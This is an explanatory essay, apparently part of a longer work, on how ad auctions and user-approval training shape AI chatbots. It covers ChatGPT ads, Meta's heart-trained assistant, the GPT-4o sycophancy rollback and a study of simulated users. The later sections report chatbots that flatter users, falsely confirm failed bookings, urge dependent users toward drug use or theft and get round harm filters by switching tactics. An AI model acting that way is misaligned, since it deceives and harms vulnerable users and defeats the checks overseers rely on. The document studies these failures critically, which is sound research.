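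The study also does not measure benefit. Both pitches in a pair described the same product, so a buyer would have received the same item whichever she picked. She could lose out only by believing something false about the product or by buying it when she would have been better off without it, and the experiment did not allow her to refuse. The study measured misrepresentation instead, which is a reason to distrust the response as evidence of benefit.

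For some future markets, these limits may matter less. El and Zou suggest that people will increasingly send AI agents to shop for them, so that one model writes the pitch and another decides whether to buy. Simulated customers would then be a fairly accurate picture of the real ones. The people behind the agents would still receive the products, though, and a seller's model would learn from their disappointment only if someone passed it on. (Training a shopping adviser on feedback that arrives after the purchase is one way to do so.)

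### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began placing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. Subscribers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans do not see them, nor do users whom OpenAI identifies as under 18.

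According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, the system picks ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". It considers the current conversation, the ad and the page it links to, the advertiser's hints about suitable topics and, if the user allows personalization, other information from her use of ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets the conversation and runs the auction.

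The auction is a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a common version, each bid is multiplied by a relevance score, the highest weighted bid wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's weighted bid. A $3 bid with a relevance of 0.9 scores 2.7 and beats a $4 bid with a relevance of 0.5, which scores 2. The winner pays 2 / 0.9, or about $2.22.

An advertiser can also ask for conversions. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that the advertiser picks one event, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and sets a maximum bid for it. The system predicts how likely a conversion is and uses that prediction to calculate a bid for the auction. With a maximum bid of 40 dollars for a sale and a predicted chance of 2%, a simple version of the calculation would give a bid of 80 cents to show the ad. The advertiser still pays by the click or by the view, whether or not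 anyone buys.

To make such predictions, OpenAI has to know who bought something. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (May 2026) introduced two tools for this. One is a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there. The other, the Conversions API, lets the advertiser's own computers send the records. Advertisers receive totals, not individual conversations. OpenAI wrote that better signals of this kind would also help it match ads to users. By August, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases.

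### Attributed sales and extra sales

As OpenAI describes it, the bidding for conversions uses a response model, not an uplift model. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the opening hours of a shoe shop has probably already decided to buy shoes, so the system would bid high to show her an ad even though she would probably buy without it.

How advertisers count sales can add to the problem. When an advertiser pays by the view, the system can also optimize for purchases by people who saw the ad, didn't click on it and bought the product later. Counting these purchases does capture more of the ways people decide, as OpenAI argues, since many look around and come back, but it also includes people who would have come back without seeing the ad.

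OpenAI is taking steps to measure uplift. Its post *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (October 5, 2026) announced more measurement tools and a new visual ad format. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the post, reports that OpenAI is exploring geographic experiments with three measurement companies, Haus, Measured and WorkMagic. In such an experiment, a company advertises in some regions but not others and compares sales, so it doesn't need a record of who saw the ad.

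The early figures in the summary mix the two kinds of measurement. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through its usual search ads, but this figure is based on customers *attributed* to the ads, whether or not the ads persuaded them. For Dose, a wellness brand, WorkMagic found a statistically significant increase in sales, and 67% of the extra purchases came from new customers. The Dose result is evidence that ads in ChatGPT can cause purchases, but it covers one brand and comes from a company that OpenAI works with, and the summary does not give the size of the increase.

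Better measurement of this sort should help advertisers stop paying to reach people who would have bought anyway. It can't show whether Dose's new customers were glad they bought the product.

OpenAI says that its auction aims to maximize value to users as well as advertisers. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told AdExchanger that she wants the advertising business to be judged by whether ads help people get things done, which would measure benefit. The results OpenAI has cited for users don't measure this. The August post mentions strong measures of trust, relevance and overall experience, and OpenAI reported that users rarely dismissed the ads in its first pilot. These results are worth tracking, but they may not show whether users benefit, since even the mild dark patterns in the sign-up experiment had no noticeable effect on people's mood.

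### Do the ads affect the answers?

OpenAI states that "Advertising does not influence the answers ChatGPT provides." If so, the 61% from the e-book experiment doesn't apply to ChatGPT's ads, because the chatbot in that experiment promoted the sponsored book in its answer. An ad below an independent answer is closer to the experiment's placement versions, in which sponsored books did only slightly better than chance, and is even more separate from the advice. The experiment suggests that this separation protects users much more than the label does, since people who saw the labels still followed the chatbot's advice.

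Using conversions to choose an ad is also different from using them to train the assistant. When the system uses them to choose ads, a purchase changes its guess about which ad to show, but the answer above the ad stays the same. If developers instead rewarded answers that led to purchases, the assistant would gradually learn to give more of them. El and Zou trained their sales models in a similar way. All the uses of purchase data that OpenAI describes are for choosing ads.

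Choosing ads by conversion can still favor misleading ones. Advertisers write many versions of their ads, and a system that shows the versions with the most expected sales keeps the most successful pitch, as step 3 of rejection fine-tuning does. If a false claim about silicone sells more watch cases, that version will appear more often unless a reviewer catches it. The damage would be limited because the claim would appear only in a labeled box, where users have some reason to be skeptical, and ChatGPT's answer could even contradict it.

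Outsiders can partly test OpenAI's statement by repeatedly asking the same model the same questions in accounts with and without ads, then checking whether the answers favor advertisers' products more often in the accounts with ads. This would detect a chatbot that receives instructions about sponsors, as the one in the e-book experiment did, but it would miss an assistant trained on conversions. That training would have changed the model itself, so subscribers who never see an ad would get the same slanted answers as everyone else. To detect that, someone would have to compare the model with a version trained without the purchase data, or inspect what OpenAI trained it on.

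## Two assistants trained on user reactions: Meta's experiment and GPT-4o

OpenAI describes using purchases to choose ads, not to train ChatGPT's answers. But both Meta and OpenAI have trained assistants on users' reactions to messages, namely hearts and thumbs, and have published accounts of the results. Meta's experiment is easier to interpret because the company trained three versions of one assistant that differed only in how heavily the training weighted hearts.

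### From hearts to a reward model

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can hold a finger on one of its messages and attach a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, set out to raise the number of hearts. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected a million of the chatbot's messages and recorded whether each had received a heart. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one, so they oversampled those messages until they made up 10% of the data.
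2. They trained a small language model to predict the chance of a heart from a message and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. This was the reward model.
3. The assistant, a larger language model, wrote four answers to a prompt from a real conversation. The program kept the answer with the highest predicted chance of a heart and trained the assistant to make it more likely. A penalty limited how far the assistant could drift from its original behavior.
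4. In the same training run, two other reward models scored answers to other sets of prompts. One predicted which answers trained annotators would find more helpful, and the other penalized unsafe answers.

Every version weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

Given one message that had received a heart and one that had not, the reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it did poorly at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only the assistant's tone or style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem.

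### More hearts, slightly worse answers

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and counted hearts on at least a million prompts per version. It measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.7% |
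| 0.1 (moderate) | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 (aggressive) | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the aggressive one. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, though some users may leave many hearts.

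Han and colleagues summarize the result as more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", though they acknowledge that both got worse. They put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Converting the score differences into preference rates is more informative. If the gap of 0.25 points between the baseline and the aggressive version were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. On the same assumption, they would prefer it to the moderate version's answer about 52% of the time. The loss of helpfulness was therefore real but modest. The share of unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions.

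The researchers had chosen hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with people coming back. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of using the assistant in the second week. People who like the assistant from the start are presumably more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so the assistant's behavior may not have caused this difference. Even if it did, the aggressive version's extra 0.028 hearts per 100 messages would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

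### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The heart-trained versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. If a user typed something unintelligible, it might say goodbye and wish them a fantastic Saturday, then say goodbye again after the next message. Han and colleagues report these repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version, but in one of their examples, the moderate version answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

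The habit came from the training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. But a contented user who is already leaving might well give a heart to any friendly reply, which would make her what marketers call a sure thing. The reward model was a response model. It learned which messages receive hearts, not how many more hearts a message gets than a different answer would have at the same point in the conversation, so it attributed hearts to "bye" that users would have left anyway.

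Reward models built on comparisons are less prone to this mistake. Han and colleagues tested whether it mattered that their data lacked pairs of answers to the same question. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and found that a reward model trained on the single answers was only 3% less accurate. But because the answers were chosen at random, the conversation gave no clue to whether the remaining answer was the preferred one. A happy user's farewell therefore could not skew this model's scores as it could those of a model trained on real heart reactions.

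Still, the extra hearts in the live test were genuine uplift, because Meta had assigned the versions at random. The cheerful tone presumably caused some of them, but the test cannot separate the effect of the tone from the effect of the goodbyes.

The companion apps in the farewell study tried to stop people from leaving, whereas this assistant said goodbye too early. A company that rewarded long conversations instead of hearts might well have gotten an assistant that tried to keep people talking. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores highly on the helpfulness model. Under that rule, a goodbye would still earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

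### Who leaves a heart?

Han and colleagues favor learning from users because professional annotators may not share ordinary people's priorities. But the people who leave hearts may not share those priorities either. Hearts are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who gets help with a spreadsheet formula may close the app without leaving a heart.

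The reward model counts a message without a heart as a negative example, whether the answer was wrong or the user never uses emojis. People who express affection easily, and conversations where affection is natural, therefore have a disproportionate influence on how the assistant talks to everyone.

The gains were also uneven, with heart reactions in the live test increasing most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. A cheerful tone may well be a benefit in some of those conversations, at least judged by what people choose. Someone working on a spreadsheet got the same retrained assistant, with fewer follow-up questions and slightly less helpful answers.

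### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. OpenAI released an update to it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and users quickly complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the assistant's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

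OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

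An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 points, so training favors flattery even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

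OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and it called this explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI released them together, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of teaching its models, so the April update may have extended an existing practice.

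Other reporting also suggests that the practice was older. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal article based partly on interviews with people who had worked on GPT-4o. They said OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

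The withdrawal did not completely remove the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version to preserve its improvements in math, science and coding.

### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of math, coding, chat performance, personality and other areas, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on attempts to misuse the model and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

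The company also ran a live test with a small number of users, recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four OpenAI employees, report that the company had tested a handful of candidate versions, including one known internally as HH, which became the April 25 update. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

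The warnings came from staff who had talked to the model at length. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

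Whichever account is right, OpenAI had to choose between trusting a few uneasy experts and trusting favorable numbers from users. It trusted the numbers, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

### What the live test measured

Neither account suggests that the live test gave a wrong result. It measured the average uplift in approval and daily return visits. By these measures HH was an improvement, and OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion with a test ten times as large.

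The company recorded whether users liked an answer, which doesn't show whether the answer helped them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. If the user gave that answer a thumbs-up, the test counted it as a success. Because users were randomly assigned, the company could conclude that the new version caused the extra thumbs-ups, but a thumbs-up would have been recorded the same way if the answer had persuaded the user to call a doctor.

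The test users liked the model but the public mocked it, possibly because a click records a reaction to a single answer, and praise that is pleasant once can become grating after a week. In its first post, OpenAI supports this explanation by saying it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The loudest critics may also have been unrepresentative. A live test reports averages, which could hide a minority who hated the flattery if most users enjoyed it or didn't notice.

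Small tests also miss rare harms. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If an update raised that rate to 0.10%, a test with 10,000 users per version would find, on average, 7 cases in one group and 10 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among hundreds of millions of users, the same increase would affect at least tens of thousands more people.

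Return visits seem a better guide to benefit than clicks, because someone who got bad advice might not come back, but people can also return to an assistant because it flatters them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". If the employees are right, HH raised return visits as well as approval, so tracking return visits would have given OpenAI another reason to release it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may use it more, but it makes frequent visits a doubtful sign of well-being.

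OpenAI could have used the same randomized groups to measure something closer to benefit. It could have asked users a week later whether an answer had helped, or checked the accuracy of a sample of answers from each group.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavior problems even when live tests look good. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful in the long run, beyond users' immediate reactions. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what people endorse on reflection, but it is still a form of approval. Georgetown Law observed in July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent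 verification.

*GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes some evidence of improvement from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In early live tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This time the live tests measured the flattery itself, not just whether people liked it. The post calls the result welcome but adds that, in the long run, training against one recognizable behavior may only teach models to hide it better.

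OpenAI still relied partly on user preferences in GPT-5, which combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained the router on signals that included which responses users preferred, when they switched models and whether answers were correct.

Many users disliked GPT-5's cooler manner, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to this message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Low's repost, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety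 systems and extensive testing. OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. Fortune (2026) estimated that the 0.1% of users who still chose it every day amounted to about 100,000 people. One of them wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. These users kept choosing GPT-4o when newer models were available, so judged by their choices, the retirement made them worse off. Thumbs-up ratings don't measure whether keeping it would have made them better off by their own later judgment or by measured outcomes.

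### Policies on engagement and ratings in 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and adds that the company optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. This does not rule out training on ratings, which the post does not discuss, or setting targets for daily users. A promise about time spent would not have prevented the April update either, because the signal OpenAI added was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

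Meta openly pursues engagement in a different product, the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long live tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in "breadth", which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in "depth", which measures how much they used them.

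Depth can mislead slightly because it averages only over people who used the characters during the test. If a new version drove away casual users, depth would rise even if nobody talked more. That is unlikely to explain the large gains here, since breadth generally rose too. One version, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Although engagement was the goal, Nie and colleagues concluded that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the reward model undervalued questions. Users also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to favor flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The results with hearts on Meta AI were similar, with the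 assistant asking fewer questions and saying more goodbyes.

Two other problems resemble mistaking response for uplift. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by identifying the activity without evaluating the answer. The reward model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed before the answer.

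Meta therefore relied mainly on annotators, who compared pairs of answers and chose the more engaging one. It used predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation of the conversation only as extra scores for selecting training examples. Even the reward based on annotators' choices could be misleading. For the twelfth version, a reward model scored the new answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but in the live test depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team now treats a share above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to produce answers that score well instead of answers that users like.

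These precautions protect engagement. Nie and colleagues rejected direct training on reactions because it was a poor way to get people to use the characters more, and they judged each release mainly by whether usage rose. They also tracked safety violations, needless refusals and whether characters followed their creators' instructions, which can catch some harmful or useless answers. But engagement figures would rise equally whether a user spent more time with a character each week because she enjoyed it or because she had stopped seeing her friends.

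## A simulated chatbot that learned which users to manipulate

Meta and OpenAI mostly reported average results for their assistants, which can hide very bad treatment of a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test whether training on approval can produce an assistant that treats a few users this badly. In its best-known experiment, 2% of users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves or others. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and encourage the harm, but still gave everyone else sensible advice.

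### The simulation

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The researchers built four settings for it:

- In therapy-talk, users tell a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger.
- In booking-assistance, users ask the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always returns an error, which users can't see.
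- In action-advice, users are unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying online gambling.
- In political-questions, users ask about a political issue in a way that reveals their own opinion.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 different openings for these conversations. In therapy-talk, each opening included notes on the user's age, job, history and character traits, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep.

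Language models also played the users. After each answer, a second copy of Llama (or, in action-advice, GPT-4o mini) rated it from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The training then repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The chatbot held 160 conversations, each from a different opening.
2. The program ranked the conversations by rating. It labeled the top 10 as thumbs-up and the bottom 10 as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.
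3. It trained the chatbot to make the answers in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), does not need two answers to the same question.
4. The updated chatbot held the next 160 conversations.

### Encouragement and false bookings

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful answers can win their approval. They first made all users gameable. Before training, almost all of the chatbot's answers in therapy-talk were unobjectionable, but within a few rounds it was encouraging whatever the user wanted to do. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to keep anyone from noticing.

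In the booking-assistance simulation, users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. No user could see the error, so gullibility had little to do with this. Someone who wrongly believes she has a flight is worse off than someone who knows she still needs to book one, but she gives a higher rating because the simulation collects it before she gets to the airport and can discover the error.

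### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to drink or steal, so the researchers mixed two kinds of users in therapy-talk. The notes on gameable users described them as dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced by it, and these users rewarded validation. The notes on the others described them as independent. According to Carroll's talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, the independent users rewarded answers that were compassionate but set boundaries.

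Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behavior and treated the rest much as it had before training. The researchers tested a chatbot from a run with 10% gameable users on two versions of the same user, a man three days off methamphetamine who feared that exhaustion would lose him his job. When notes about him said he was overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small dose. When the notes said he was open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his three days and suggested exercise or meditation.

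The share of gameable users made almost no difference to how badly the chatbot treated them. In a post about the study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the share. At 2%, about three conversations in each batch of 160 would involve a gameable user, and over many rounds that was enough for the chatbot to learn to manipulate such users.

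The chatbot learned to target gameable users even without being told they were gullible. In one follow-up experiment, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. The researchers think a note about gullibility may have made the safety-trained model more careful. In another follow-up, the openings were identical, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from how they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

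### Why averages and benchmarks missed it

If 2% of users are gameable and a chatbot gives harmful answers to all of them and nobody else, 98% of its answers are fine and average satisfaction goes up. Standard benchmarks did no better at revealing the problem. The researchers tested for sycophancy by checking whether the model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user hinted at one, and whether it praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also counted toxic completions of unfinished sentences. Even training on gameable users alone often had little effect on these scores, and with 2% gameable users, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

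None of the test prompts included notes about a dependent user, so nothing in them would trigger the harmful behavior. The researchers guess that adding such notes would make the scores much worse. But a tester would have to know which cue to add, and few would think to include a fondness for red.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes in one test, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The chatbot usually recommended the drug anyway and, in one answer, wrote that the doctors were wrong.

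Tests have improved since then. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with real participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behavior change.

Williams and Carroll have worked on a different approach at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The method takes real ChatGPT conversations, cuts them off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then counts the misbehavior. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from prompts that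 earlier models had failed on. The estimated rates were less reliable. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehavior per 100,000 answers, but the actual figure was 35.2.

Replaying real conversations could trigger targeted behavior that a benchmark misses, because the conversations include whatever users revealed about themselves. If the chatbot manipulated 2% of users, there would be up to 2,000 cases per 100,000 conversations, which would be easy to count as long as the model reviewing them detected the manipulation.

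### Safety training and a second model as filter

The researchers tried to prevent the harmful behavior in two ways. One was to continue safety training alongside the training on approval, using public collections of harmless and harmful answers. In therapy-talk, this improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm, even when safety examples made up most of the training data. Like the benchmarks, the safety examples presumably contained no notes about dependent users, so the chatbot could follow them and still encourage the users who rewarded it.

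The other remedy used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles, one with a strict cutoff on a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere.

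In therapy-talk and political-questions, the chatbot became harmful even though GPT-4o mini filtered out most of the harmful conversations. The post suggests that the chatbot extrapolated. If users consistently prefer the slightly more indulgent of two harmless answers, a model may learn to be more indulgent in general, to the point of giving answers the filter would have removed.

In booking-assistance and action-advice, the filter let much of the bad behavior through. The researchers had told GPT-4o mini that users couldn't see the failed bookings and that hiding an error was deception. This stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. In Carroll's example, when a user wants tickets for an international film festival, the chatbot says that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. The user would discover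 a false confirmation on arriving at the festival, but she may never find out why she didn't go. Carroll compares filtering to whack-a-mole because blocking one tactic leaves the incentive to find another.

### Why training on approval optimizes uplift

Nobody told the chatbot to look for susceptible users. It found them because training on approval is a form of uplift modeling.

Let x be everything the model can see about a user and the conversation so far, and let p(x, a) be the probability that this user approves of answer a. Pick any fixed answer b, such as a polite refusal, as the baseline. The uplift of answer a is then

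uplift(x, a) = p(x, a) − p(x, b)

The last term doesn't depend on a, so the answer with the highest chance of approval also has the highest uplift, whatever the baseline. If the baseline is no answer, there is nothing to approve of, and uplift equals the chance of approval. Across a fixed set of users and conversations, an assistant's average approval and average uplift also differ only by a constant, so raising one by a point raises the other by a point.

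The bank that mailed its keenest customers was choosing whom to send the same letter, and its mistake was to compare p(x, a) across people with different baselines. An assistant compares possible answers for one user, so the baseline is the same for every answer and cancels out of the comparison.

Uplift also has to be causal, which it is here because language models choose their answers partly at random. Once x is fixed, nothing else about the user affects which answer she gets, so each sampled answer is a small randomized experiment. Some training methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), make the comparison explicit by sampling several answers to the same prompt and training on the differences in their scores. If one answer scores 8 and the average is 6, the difference of 2 estimates that answer's uplift over the model's usual answer.

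An invented example shows why this leads to targeting. Suppose the chatbot can give either a candid answer or a validating one:

| User | Approves of candid answer | Approves of validating answer | Uplift from validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable (2% of users) | 20% | 90% | +70 points |
| Other (98% of users) | 80% | 30% | −50 points |

With the candid answer as the baseline and validation as the treatment, gameable users are persuadables and many of the others are sleeping dogs. Answering everyone candidly gets 78.8% approval, while validating everyone gets 31.2%. Validating only the gameable users gets 80.2%, the highest possible rate. If only 0.2% of users were gameable, targeting them would raise average approval by only 0.14 points, but validation would still be the best-rated answer for each of them.

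When a model can't reliably distinguish gameable users from others, validating a user has the higher expected reward once the probability that the user is gameable exceeds about 42%. Such a model will sometimes validate users who aren't gameable, as the chatbot did when the openings were identical.

### Where the equivalence fails

The argument compares answers to the same user at the same point in a conversation. But KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, ranked conversations with different users against each other, so a generous user's conversation could end up in the top 10 whatever the chatbot said. The answers a particular user rated higher were still more likely to make the top 10, which is presumably why the chatbot learned to target people. But it could also have learned habits that merely occur around happy users, like the goodbyes in Meta's experiment.

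The equivalence also no longer holds if the system decides whom to contact. An assistant that sends notifications to the users most likely to react repeats the bank's mistake.

Over longer periods, a chatbot's answers affect what users ask next and whether they come back at all. As with Meta's measure of depth, an update can raise the approval rate just by driving away users who disapprove of its answers. Counting total approvals from everyone who was there at the start would fix this, but developers would have to track people who had left.

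### Are real users like the simulated ones?

The researchers decided that some simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, and they gave the chatbot a cue to who those users were. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people are like this or how easy they are to recognize. Williams and colleagues concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. But they argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful encouragement, because a chatbot will learn to find them through training.

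This reply assumes that real feedback would separate the two groups clearly enough. Small differences in effect are hard to learn, as the student aid trials showed. In the invented example above, the effects of validation on the two groups differ by 120 points. If they differed by 6, training would need about 400 times as many conversations to learn the difference equally well, though a company with hundreds of millions of users may have that many.

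Simulated users are also poor substitutes for individual people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people and finds that the simulated users are too cooperative and give uniformly more positive feedback. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that simulated users rank four chatbots in roughly the same order as real people do, but are bad at predicting the individual judgments that targeting depends on.

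The main part of PRISM-X involved real people. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots. One version learned from everyone's ratings, and the other also learned a separate profile for each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people compared both versions with the original model without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained versions, which had also become more sycophantic and more eager to form a relationship with the user. But the personal profiles added very little.

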